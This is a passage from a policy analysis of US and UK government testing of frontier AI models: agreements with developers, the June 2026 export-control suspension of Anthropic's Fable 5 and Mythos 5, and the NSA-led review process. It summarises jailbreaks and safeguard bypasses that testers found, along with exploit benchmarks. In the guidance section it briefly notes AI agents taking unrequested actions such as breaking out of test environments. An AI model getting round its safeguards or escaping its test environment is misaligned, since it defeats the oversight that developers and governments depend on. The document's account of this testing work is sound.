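Musk's company had signed an agreement with the center barely two weeks before he reportedly lobbied against a voluntary framework that would have involved longer model testing and a role for the National Security Agency. His opposition suggests that he did not want government testing for its own sake, since the framework would have provided more of it. He may have seen the center's agreement as an easy way to avoid more demanding oversight, although he could also have liked the center and distrusted the intelligence agencies.

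Sacks's objection exposes a weakness in the model. According to Kahn, he feared that voluntary vetting would work like a licence, and that a later administration could easily make it mandatory. Ropes & Gray similarly warned that voluntary frameworks with many participants tend to become standards that everyone has to meet. If they are right, signing also makes compulsion more likely in the long run. Suppose a signature lowers the chance of a law this year by 20 percentage points but raises the chance of a later, equally costly one by 10. Then d is only 0.10 overall, the expected loss avoided is 20, and the developer in the invented example refuses.

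### The order to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days after Trump signed the voluntary order, his commerce secretary used a compulsory power against Anthropic. The company had released two versions of the same model on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive work.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick. It required the company to obtain an export licence before any foreign national, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own employees, could use either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

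The government had acted on a report from Amazon, not a finding by the US center. Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that got the model to point out software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, identified Amazon as the "trusted partner" whose report led to the ban. SiliconANGLE reported that some observers first suspected the UK institute's jailbreak was the cause, but The Wall Street Journal traced the government's alarm to the Amazon report.

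Anthropic replied that the findings were trivial. It later tested other models and said that several weaker ones could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including a rival's, could write the same demonstration. The company argued that the government would halt almost all new releases if it applied this standard to everyone.

#### The legal basis

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains the letter's two legal grounds. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows the department to place interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations allows the Bureau of Industry and Security to tell a company that it needs a licence for particular exports. The bureau may do so when there is an unacceptable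 risk that the goods will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

Both grounds were open to challenge. The department had never treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. It had also advised industry in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely, without receiving the code, was not an export. A bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests lawmakers thought it lacked that power. The military intelligence regulation applies to specific countries, while the letter covered foreigners everywhere. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, arguing in part that it exceeded the government's authority.

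#### How long it lasted, and what the center did

The government relaxed the order in stages. On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after the letter, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. Digital Policy Alert's *United States government adopted export control directive to suspend access* gives the same start and end dates for the measure.

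The US center's known role came after the order. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests and answers, and said the classifier blocked the technique in the Amazon report in more than 99 per cent of cases. It also blocked harmless coding requests more often than before. The center's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong", according to Anthropic. The center has no power over exports, and there is no public account of it requesting or approving the order.

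However, it belongs to the department that issued the order. Lutnick supervised both NIST, which asks developers for models, and the Bureau of Industry and Security, which can restrict them. A developer might reasonably wonder whether something it shows NIST could end up in a letter from the Bureau.

#### What the suspension did to other developers' incentives

Bove cites a Politico report that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. If those requests came before the letter, as seems likely, the case is close to the targeted penalty in the bargaining model, because the company refused and the government then imposed a burden on it alone.

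The cost could have been very large. Investors had valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May, and the company had just filed to go public. Bove noted that investors buying shares would have to consider the risk that the government would turn off Anthropic's models again.

Anthropic became more cooperative afterwards, promising designated government partners more early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, with Anthropic engineers on hand during the tests. It also offered to report serious jailbreaks quickly, set up teams for joint research, give the government computing power, and work on a common industry standard. In a letter that reporters saw, Lutnick reserved the right to reinstate the licence requirement if Anthropic did not keep its commitments. Breaking these promises therefore carried a specific penalty, which no known term of the center's agreements provides.

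The White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners, and OpenAI agreed without being sent a letter. The company said that this kind of process should not become the "long-term default". It also called the limited launch the strongest path to a wider release within weeks, in a statement that Mayer Brown quoted without naming the company. OpenAI had just watched the government take a competitor's best models off the market, so it had reason to expect that refusing would hurt its business.

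The episode also made signing look less worthwhile. Anthropic had a working relationship with the center and had invited the government to attack Fable 5 before launch, but the government still issued the order because of a report from another company. Just Security found it unclear why the government had singled out Anthropic, and noted speculation that the earlier Pentagon dispute was the reason. Kahn had already seen uneven treatment in May, when the White House stopped Anthropic from giving more companies access to Mythos but did not apply the same scrutiny to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was nearly as capable. Developers who conclude that penalties depend on politics will not expect an agreement with the center to protect them.

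An agreement might still shorten a penalty. Officials needed some basis for lifting the order, and researchers who already knew Anthropic's safeguards could presumably assess the new ones faster than others could. When the controls ended, Lutnick said the government had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, although no American law requires approval for an AI model.

Meta is the main evidence against a strong targeted threat. It still has no announced agreement, although officials were pressing it in the same month they acted against Anthropic, and it has suffered no publicly known penalty. It has cooperated in part, though, by joining the September accord with the White House, whose signers agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

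### State and European law

Developers also face laws that apply whether or not they sign an agreement with the US center. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model, and to report critical safety incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois has taken up the subject in SB 315. Neither the California law nor the New York one requires a developer to let a government test its model.

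These laws put little of the pressure on developers that the bargaining model describes. California will enforce SB 53 against a company whether or not it works with the center, so signing an agreement does not prevent enforcement. The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks, and the European Commission can likewise enforce it whether or not a developer has signed.

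The laws can raise B, the benefit of being tested. A developer's report under SB 53 has to state to what extent outside evaluators took part in its risk assessments, and a government laboratory is a respected evaluator to name. Tests done with the center can also help a developer prepare the evaluations that European law requires. How much work this saves is uncertain, because the Commission does not have to accept American results.

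State laws may also give developers a political reason to cooperate with Washington. Companies that operate nationally would generally prefer one set of rules to fifty, and the administration has taken their side. Trump ordered federal agencies in December 2025 to challenge state AI regulation, and the White House asked Congress for a single national standard the following March, as Ropes & Gray recounts. Overriding the states is easier to defend if the federal government does its own testing. Developers hope to avoid a growing collection of compulsory state laws, but their chance of doing so depends far more on Congress than on whether any one company signs a testing agreement.

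European pressure has had little effect on Meta either. In July 2025 it refused to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, which most of its large American competitors accepted. Its reluctance therefore began well before the American threats of 2026.

### Do developers want the testing?

The rival explanation is that B is larger than C. A developer in that position signs even when there is no threat at all.

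Anthropic believes that the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a process set by statute, and in June it asked for rules "codified in strong regulation" that would apply equally to all frontier developers. A company that wants compulsory testing has little reason to fear a law requiring it, and may even benefit because its competitors would face the same delays. Anthropic objected to the June order because it came without a fair and transparent process.

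Such statements are weak evidence on their own, because a company that signed out of fear would also say it valued the work. Sources told Axios in May that the companies saw a need to cooperate with the government "to avoid more draconian steps", and that they also wanted to get defensive cyber tools to defenders faster.

The companies' behavior when the threat was low is more informative. After Trump revoked Biden's reporting requirements, few developers can have expected compulsory federal testing in the summer of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic still kept working with the center and made the security fixes they described that September. If the threat explained their cooperation, they would have done less. They may have continued partly to stay on good terms with the government, which was also a customer, but they could have done that without fixing anything.

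It is harder to tell why OpenAI and Anthropic originally signed. They joined in August 2024, when Biden's order was still in force and California's legislature was about to pass SB 1047, which was tougher than SB 53 and which the governor later vetoed. Because the two companies faced a threat of regulation at the time, their signing doesn't show that they would have joined without one.

The timing of the later agreements also leaves the companies' motives unclear. The center had offered testing since 2024, but NIST announced no agreement with Google DeepMind, Microsoft or xAI until May 2026. If these companies wanted the testing, something must have made it more attractive that spring. Mythos could have done so by showing that models were becoming dangerous in ways that outside experts could help measure. But Mythos also led the White House to consider compulsory review, which the companies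 may have signed to avoid.

The companies' dealings with the UK institute are slight evidence of their motives, because the American threats did not apply there. Google DeepMind signed a research agreement with the institute five months before its American agreement, and Microsoft signed both of its agreements in the same month. Both companies seem to have wanted at least some government testing for its own sake. xAI has announced no comparable British agreement, and its owner reportedly fought the May order, so its behaviour fits the threat explanation best of all the signatories'.

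## What the tests find and what changes afterwards

Government testers have repeatedly found ways around the protections on American models, and developers have fixed at least some of these weaknesses, in one case within a working day. No finding by a voluntary office is publicly known to have delayed or stopped a release. Outsiders see only part of the work, though. The US center has published far more about Chinese models it downloaded than about American models it tested under agreement, and in June 2026 White House officials told it to stop publishing assessments.

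### One evaluation from start to finish

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) gives the fullest public account of an evaluation, the UK institute's work on OpenAI's protections against biological misuse. The testing began in May 2025 and continued through the July release of ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user, and the August release of GPT-5.

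An evaluation starts when the developer provides a model in a form worth testing. OpenAI supplied unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models with certain guardrails removed, and its internal guidance on biological misuse. It also let the testers read the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations, so they could find weak points faster than by guessing. OpenAI's engineers volunteered extra work to provide this. UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* credits the "in-depth model access" that OpenAI and Anthropic gave the institute.

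Next, the testers choose their tasks. The institute was testing OpenAI's protections, not the models' abilities, so it looked for universal jailbreaks. OpenAI's own policies defined what counted as biological misuse. An office that thinks a developer's definition is wrong can only try to persuade the developer to change it.

The developer's help matters during the tests too. OpenAI stopped its systems from banning the testers' accounts, switched off some protections so the testers could examine others separately, and built new configurations as results came in. This made the testing faster, but it also made the results harder to interpret because ordinary attackers have none of these advantages. OpenAI said some of the failures would be much harder for them to trigger.

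During testing, teams from the institute and OpenAI met about once a week, and the institute submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards in response, and the institute attacked them again.

OpenAI decided what to fix. It responded to some reports by changing the product and to others by retraining its classifiers or changing how it enforced its policies. It did not say how many reports led to a fix. According to OpenAI, the institute considered the safeguards substantially stronger by the end. The testers could still find universal jailbreaks, but only with sophisticated techniques that set off many warnings, so OpenAI would probably have caught and banned a real attacker.

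The institute's page contained no findings. Like NIST's page, it referred readers to the posts that OpenAI and Anthropic published that September, so the public learned what the two companies chose to disclose, in the companies' own words.

### Faults and fixes

The US center's best-documented finding also concerns ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI gave the center's staff early access, which helped them understand how the system worked, but they attacked it only after release. They found two new security flaws that, in certain circumstances, could have let a skilled attacker take control of the computer systems the agent was using in a session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in.

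The center's staff first thought the two flaws were harmless because OpenAI's other protections blocked an attack. After more work they got past those protections too, and the complete attack succeeded about half the time. In a shorter test, the staff might have recorded both flaws as harmless. OpenAI fixed them within one business day of hearing about them.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a longer series of tests on the company's classifiers. Both offices examined several versions before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and continued testing afterwards. Anthropic gave them models with every level of protection, from none to full, and showed them the scores that the classifiers assigned to each attempt. The teams were in daily contact at critical times.

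Most of the faults involved a classifier failing to recognize harmful material that had been disguised. Anthropic patched some of these and improved its detection of others. One universal jailbreak exposed a weakness in a safeguard's design, so the company rebuilt the safeguard's architecture instead of blocking only that attack. It was still using another recent jailbreak to improve its safeguards when it published the post. Anthropic did not say how many faults there were, how quickly it fixed them, or which office found each one.

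These accounts are good evidence that the testing changed products, because the companies describe specific faults and repairs. They are weaker evidence of how much safer the products became, because neither company published the success rate of the same attacks before and after its repairs, and both had an interest in presenting the collaboration as a success. OpenAI might also have found some of the faults without government help, but it had put more than 5,000 hours of testing into its biological safeguards across three campaigns, and the institute still found over a dozen problems.

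### What the center publishes about Chinese models

The US and UK offices began testing American models jointly in late 2024. Since then, the US center's most detailed public reports have been about Chinese models. It published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models in September 2025. In November, the center, then called CAISI, evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and found that it was the most capable Chinese model at its release but trailed the leading American ones.

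The longest recent example is CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), which runs to 21 pages. The center didn't need Z.ai's consent. Its staff downloaded the weights and ran the model on servers the center controlled, using the settings Z.ai recommended. They also repeated two of the company's tests to check that they had set the model up correctly.

The table gives some of the center's scores as percentages. ExploitBench contains 41 recent security flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, and measures how far a model gets towards a working attack on each. CTF Archive is a set of hacking puzzles. In PortBench, which the center has not made public, a model rewrites programs in a different language. SWE-Bench Verified contains real software bugs for a model to fix, and GPQA Diamond contains graduate-level science questions.

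| Test | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 21.4 | not available | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF Archive | 39.3 | 32 (estimate) | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 75.3 | 73.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| GPQA Diamond | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |

GLM-5.2 trails GPT-5.5 by less than 6 points on the public software test but by 36 points on the center's private one. The two tests involve different work, but part of the difference may be that models had seen material from the public test during training. Z.ai had claimed that its model's coding ability was between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but the center found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a private test.

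To compare models over time, the center combines the test results into one scale, on which a 400-point increase multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. If one model has an even chance of solving a task, a model 400 points higher will solve it about 91 per cent of the time. On this scale, GLM-5.2 matched the overall ability of GPT-5.2, a model from six months earlier, and the cyber skills of Opus 4.6, a model from four months earlier.

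Whether GLM-5.2 refused hacking requests depended on how the center presented them. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious requests but none of the ten ExploitBench tasks that the center gave it to carry out step by step. It also answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models did. These results understate the risk, because anyone who downloads the weights can remove the refusals.

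UK AISI and CAISI jointly assessed Moonshot's next major model, Kimi K3, which the company released on 16 July 2026 with plans to publish the weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July, before that deadline. The two offices ran only some of their cyber tests because of how the model was hosted.

One test was a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average and finished the attack in one of ten attempts. GLM-5.2 averaged 11 steps, while the most capable American models, with their outer layer of safeguards off, averaged 28.5. The network had no defenders, and the testers had deliberately left a way through it. A model that finishes the exercise can attack a small, poorly defended network, but it might fail against a well-defended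 one.

On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent and never reached the most serious outcome, in which the attacker can run any code on the target. The best American models reached it on about 20 of the 41 flaws. The same document lists GLM-5.2 at 24 per cent, but the center's earlier report lists it at 21.4 per cent. Neither document explains the difference, so small gaps between models in these tests deserve little weight.

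### How much Americans learn about American models

The center has published few scores for unreleased American models. Those for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic never put on general sale, are among them, and they appear only as a comparison in a report about a Chinese model. The center tested Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with their system-level safeguards, such as filters, switched off. The public versions have those safeguards on, so the comparison depended on help from American companies.

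The American columns also show how little can be learned from a score without a full report. GPT-5.5 did better than Mythos Preview on the hacking puzzles, though the gap is small enough to be chance, and Mythos Preview did much better on ExploitBench. A reader deciding which model is more dangerous would want to know where each one failed and how hard its protections were to get around. The GLM-5.2 report compares the publicly available safeguards of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, but it has no detailed assessment of either model.

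The UK institute publishes more about American models. In 2026 it issued cyber evaluations of Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model. It also contributes findings to system cards, the documents developers publish about a model's abilities and risks. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's card for Mythos and Fable each list several vulnerabilities that the UK institute found, but none from the US center.

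The center may have found nothing new in those models, or it may have reported its findings only to the companies and other agencies. The second explanation is plausible because the 2025 accounts show that the center's staff can find serious faults when they have time and access. But a customer reading the system cards cannot tell which explanation is right.

There is a fair argument for publishing less about American models. A report on an unreleased model may disclose a company's secrets or help attackers before the company has fixed the fault, whereas a report on a model that anyone can download warns people about something they can already get. The argument weakens once the model is on sale and the fault is fixed. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed such faults themselves in 2025.

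### Whether a finding has ever stopped a release

Testing has changed what developers release. OpenAI strengthened its prototypes in response to the UK institute's reports before it launched ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and Anthropic changed classifiers that the two offices had tested before launch. Neither company has reported moving a launch date because of a government finding. OpenAI said it had deliberately not tied the British work to any one launch, so a bad result would not automatically have delayed the product.

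The cases in which the US government did hold back a model are poor evidence of the center's influence. In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after a report from Amazon, and the center seems to have tested the model only days before it went offline. Transformer found that those evaluations had little effect on the decision, although officials reportedly briefed Chris Fall, then the center's director, on the model's technical capabilities. Transformer also described the center as peripheral to the White House's decisions to delay and then approve GPT-5.6. These judgments rest partly on press accounts and unnamed sources, and might not reflect advice Fall gave in private.

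The center's tests of Anthropic's new safeguards, which the company says were favourable, played a clearer part in getting the models back on the market. But nobody outside government knows whether the department would have kept the models offline if the center had found the safeguards weak.

On 3 August, five senators asked for the missing rules in a letter published by Senator Schiff's office (2026). They asked which agencies evaluate models and decide on restrictions, and what part the center plays. They also asked how officials distinguish between an isolated jailbreak, a fault the company can repair, and an ability too dangerous to release. Without an answer, a developer that receives a bad result from the center cannot know whether to fix the model or cancel its release.

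The joint assessment found that Kimi K3's safeguards had not stopped the model from attempting attacks, but its developer, Moonshot, had no agreement with the center and no known duty to respond. The offices could warn potential users but could not make the company fix the model.

### More than 40 evaluations

NIST's May 2026 count of "more than 40 such evaluations" is the best public measure of how much work the center does under its agreements. If the count starts with the first agreements in August 2024, the center averaged about two evaluations a month, a respectable pace for a small office. Developers were evidently giving it access to their models repeatedly, sometimes before release.

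The word "such" makes the number hard to interpret. The previous sentence covers evaluations before release, assessments after release and "other research", so the 40 could include all three. NIST also did not define what counts as one evaluation. If the center counted tests of a model's cyber skills, biological knowledge and safeguards as three evaluations, 40 would amount to 13 or 14 models. The number might also include repeat tests of the same model after an update.

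The count also doesn't show how long the center had with each model, which developers took part, or how many evaluations found a serious fault. Forty quick runs of standard tests would be worth less than four investigations as thorough as the one that found the ChatGPT Agent flaws. To judge the center's effect, an outsider would need to know how many faults it reported and how many the developers fixed, and NIST has published neither number.

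### The halt in publication

Unnamed sources told the Wall Street Journal that in the week after Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told the center to stop publishing model assessments while the government put the order into effect. Testing continued. The same sources said the White House had also told the center to take down its May announcement about working with Google, Microsoft and xAI. Hindustan Times carried the story as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

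The administration has not publicly explained the halt. The order created a separate, classified process for measuring cyber abilities, and officials may have worried that the center's public scores would reveal how close a model was to the secret threshold. Some officials thought instead that Cairncross and his allies wanted more control over testing.

Republicans objected first. On 30 June Ted Budd, a senator from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios asking them to let the center publish again where possible. In the letter, which his office included in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), he supported the National Security Agency's role in testing. But he argued that outside researchers build on the center's work, and that its findings about DeepSeek's security flaws had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models.

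The center resumed publishing about Chinese models after a halt of about six weeks at most. It completed its GLM-5.2 assessment on 8 July and released it on 17 July (CAISI, 2026). The report is dated 8 July but includes Z.ai's market value as of 17 July, so someone was still editing it on the day of its release. The Kimi K3 assessment followed six days later.

In its AI Action Plan, the administration had told the center to study whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points or censor their answers, and to publish the results as appropriate. The GLM-5.2 report covers abilities, security and safeguards but does not return to the subject of censorship.

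On 13 August Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, sent Howard Lutnick four questions about the center. Khanna (2026) asked:

- why the White House had removed two of the center's directors, why the center had taken down documents about its agreements, and why officials had blocked its reports;
- how the department would respond to the weaknesses in Kimi K3 and prevent similar trouble with later Chinese models;
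- how it would measure the risks of advanced Chinese models while the center had no permanent director;
- whether the center would test future Chinese models for propaganda and censorship.

He wanted answers by 1 September. In November, the White House still did not respond to specific questions from the Associated Press about the center.

The news agency reported that month that the center had stopped publishing its research. That claim is too broad, given the two July assessments, but it fits the center's record on American models. The center appears to have published no assessment of a named model since the one on Kimi K3, and in late November its page on the NIST site still featured GLM-5.2 as news.

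The center resumed issuing guidance in the autumn. In October, it and the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026). It sets out ten voluntary practices, including notifying the government, for companies whose AI agents take significant actions that nobody told them to take, such as breaking out of a test environment. If companies report these incidents, the center may learn about failures that its own tests missed.

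NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), on which the center asked for comments on 24 November, is a draft about measuring uplift, the extra ability a person gains from using a model. In a hypothetical trial, 100 people without laboratory training attempt a harmless stand-in for a dangerous procedure. Fifty may use the model and the internet, and the other fifty only the internet. If 15 people in the first group succeed and 5 in the second, the model has raised the success rate from 10 to 30 per cent. A model could answer nearly every question in a biology test and still provide little uplift if people could find the same answers online or if the difficult part was the laboratory work.

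The draft follows an earlier one on automated tests, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which was open for comment until 31 March. Uplift studies are slower and more expensive than automated tests because they need human participants, and an office that has a model for two weeks before launch would struggle to complete one. Comments on the new draft close on 22 February 2027.

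## How the office works with other agencies

The US center's own staff cannot test for everything that worries the government. The center also needs weapons specialists, classified information, computers approved to handle it and, at times, help from an agency that can give orders. Since November 2024 it has chaired a taskforce through which other agencies provide some of these. In June 2026, however, Trump gave the lead role in a new testing process to one of those agencies, the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks.

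### What the center borrows

Suppose a tester asks a model how to correct a flaw in a nuclear weapon design, and the model gives a long, confident answer. If the answer is wrong, the model is less dangerous than it looks, but only someone who knows how such weapons work can tell. Most of those people work at the Energy Department's national laboratories, and they are not allowed to discuss the details with colleagues who lack a clearance.

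The Energy and Commerce departments signed a memorandum in 2024 that lets the laboratories lend the center their specialists and technical capacity, according to the Department of Energy's *DOE and Commerce Department Sign Memorandum of Understanding* (2024). They planned to develop classified evaluations of models' chemical and biological risks and to work on technology that protects personal and commercial data. That protection should matter to a developer whose model is placed on a government computer.

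On cyberattacks, the center can turn to the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of the Department of Homeland Security that helps civilian agencies and companies defend their networks. If the center found that a model could exploit a common flaw, CISA could issue a directive requiring civilian federal agencies to patch it, but CISA could not order the developer to change the model.

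The center also has a memorandum with the General Services Administration, which buys technology for the federal government. If federal buyers came to prefer models that the center had tested, developers would have a commercial reason to submit their models for testing.

In return, the center offers these agencies its relationships with developers. According to slides that NIST (2026) prepared for a March briefing, the center's memoranda provide privileged access to models before and after release, confidential sharing of results, and a waiver of the developer's terms of service so that testers can look for jailbreaks.

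### The TRAINS Taskforce

The center brings these agencies together in the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* announced it on 20 November 2024. The first members were:

- the Department of Defense, including the NSA and the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office;
- the Department of Energy and ten of its national laboratories, among them Pacific Northwest, which described its role in an article of its own (PNNL, 2024);
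- the Department of Homeland Security, including CISA;
- the National Institutes of Health.

The members develop new tests, assess risks together and attack models to find weaknesses. Their subjects include nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, critical infrastructure and conventional military uses.

NIST reported in May 2026 that participants came from more than 10 agencies. Its March slides listed only the original members, so either several agencies joined that spring or NIST had started counting bodies such as the NSA and CISA separately from their departments.

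The taskforce implemented a national security memorandum that Biden had issued the month before. The memorandum made the center the main point of contact between government and industry for testing advanced models. According to NIST's summary, it also directed the center to test at least two models within 180 days, before their release, coordinate classified testing for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and plan cyber and nuclear tests with the NSA and the Energy Department. In March 2026, NIST still called the center a "central hub" for government testing.

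One of the taskforce's stated goals is to pass findings to the national security agencies "for use in their mission space", so those agencies can use at least some of what they learn for their own work. However, the findings might be only general assessments of what models can do, and a developer's agreement may restrict what the taskforce can share.

The taskforce's effect is hard to judge because it does not appear to have published any of its assessments. The taskforce gives the center knowledge and equipment but no authority over developers, since none of its members can use it to order a company to submit a model.

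### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

Trump's order of 2 June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), created a second way for the government to see unreleased models. Section 3 divides the work among many offices.

The Treasury, the Defense Department (acting through the NSA), and Homeland Security (acting through CISA) had 60 days to design the process. They had to consult the White House chief of staff (through the national cyber director), the president's science adviser, and the commerce secretary (through the director of NIST). NIST could therefore give an opinion on the design, but the three departments did not have to follow it.

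Their first job was to build a classified benchmark that measures how well a model can carry out advanced cyber operations. They also had to set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". They may share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so the government can tell a company that its model is covered without explaining why.

The NSA director then decides whether a particular model is covered, after consulting the national cyber director, the science adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, other defence officials. The order does not list NIST among those to consult at this stage.

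The departments also had to design a voluntary framework for developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model it is still building would count as covered. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the model's planned release to trusted partners, and help choose those partners. The government has to accept conditions on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider threats and intellectual property. The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, which may be weeks before the public does.

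Section 3 ends by ruling out any mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new models. That clause applies only to section 3, and section 5 preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws. The Commerce Department could therefore restrict two Anthropic models under export law ten days later without contradicting the order. Under section 5, the order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court. If the agencies kept a model for 45 days, the developer could not sue them for breaking the order, although it might have a claim under a separate contract.

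This process covers only cyber capabilities, so it would miss a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking. The government would have to learn about that model some other way, most likely through the center's agreements. The Congressional Research Service noted that agencies must pay for the order's work from existing budgets, and that the process could miss dangerous models if developers decline to take part, if the threshold is too narrow or if the review is too short.

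#### The NSA as author and judge

In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA director has authority both to set the standard and to decide which models meet it. Nobody outside the process has the expertise and access to catch an error. The federation also criticises the lack of criteria for choosing trusted partners, because without them a company cannot tell whether it qualifies.

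The NSA also has its own interest in using the models. Three days after the order, Trump signed a memorandum telling the national security agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff. In late August, Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said the agency wanted "access to all the models", as ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba* (2026) reports. The agency may therefore be tempted to set the threshold low, since a lower threshold would bring it more models.

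One argument for the arrangement is that the NSA probably knows more about advanced cyberattacks than any other candidate, and a threshold written without that knowledge could be badly wrong. Another is that the decision has limited legal consequences, because a covered developer receives an invitation that it may refuse. If the NSA wrongly declares a model covered, the company can object or decline. It is more worrying if the NSA wrongly decides that a dangerous model falls below the threshold, because the developer has no reason to complain and outsiders have no way to find out.

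### A model's way through the process

Northfield, the imaginary company that withheld a model from the center, might decide to cooperate with its next one. Under the published order, its calendar could look like this:

- **11 January 2027:** Northfield asks the government whether the model it is finishing would be covered.
- **25 January:** The NSA director decides that it would. The two-week wait is a guess, because the order sets no deadline for the decision.
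- **1 February:** Northfield gives the government access. While the agencies test the model, the two sides choose a bank, a power company and a maker of security software as trusted partners.
- **3 March:** The 30 days end and the partners receive the model. They use it to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems.
- **31 March:** Northfield puts the model on sale.

The government has the model for 58 days before the public does, but most of that time was Northfield's choice. The order requires no gap between the partners' access and the public launch, so the company could have put the model on sale on 4 March. It could also have offered the government ten days instead of 30.

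On 22 February, the testers find that the model can break into a common type of industrial control system. They can warn Northfield and the equipment's manufacturer. The order has no pass mark, so Northfield may strengthen its safeguards, postpone the launch or go ahead with it. An official who wanted to stop the release would need to persuade the company or find legal authority in another law.

The center could test the same model during those weeks under its own agreement with Northfield, covering biology and chemistry as well as hacking. If the NSA director had decided on 25 January that the model was not covered, the center's tests might have been the only ones the government ran before launch. The center has some role in the order's process, according to a Reuters story that the radio station KELO-AM carried in October, but no public document describes that role.

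Northfield's real timetable might differ because the detailed rules are secret.

### The secret framework

The government began working out those rules with companies in early summer. Stan (2026), in *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models*, relayed a Financial Times report that the rules would set benchmarks and timelines for advanced models and clarify who could access them in the United States and abroad.

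CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reports that a White House official confirmed on 3 August that the framework was complete but gave no details. An official told Semafor that the work had met its 1 August deadline (*White House silent on public release of its AI framework*). People familiar with the plans said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had still not seen the details when officials prepared to brief companies on 4 August. The White House says it had discussed a framework with OpenAI and Anthropic, though it could have done so without showing either company the final version.

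At the briefing, officials told companies that they would exempt open-weight models, including those of Chinese competitors, according to The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. The center already tests such models and can usefully continue to do so. The exemption also means that an American developer could spend 30 days in review while a Chinese company released a comparable model without review. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had wanted mandatory reviews for both open-weight and closed models.

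The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026) relayed another leaked detail from Axios: the government would host submitted models in secure environments, and the developer's own employees would face limits on using them during the 30 days. This would be a serious burden for a company that relies on its newest model to write code and do research. The report is second-hand, and the government has not confirmed it.

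The White House had not published the framework by 10 September, when CBS News reported that neither the government nor the companies had to release the results or disclose who took part. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. It does not appear to have been published since.

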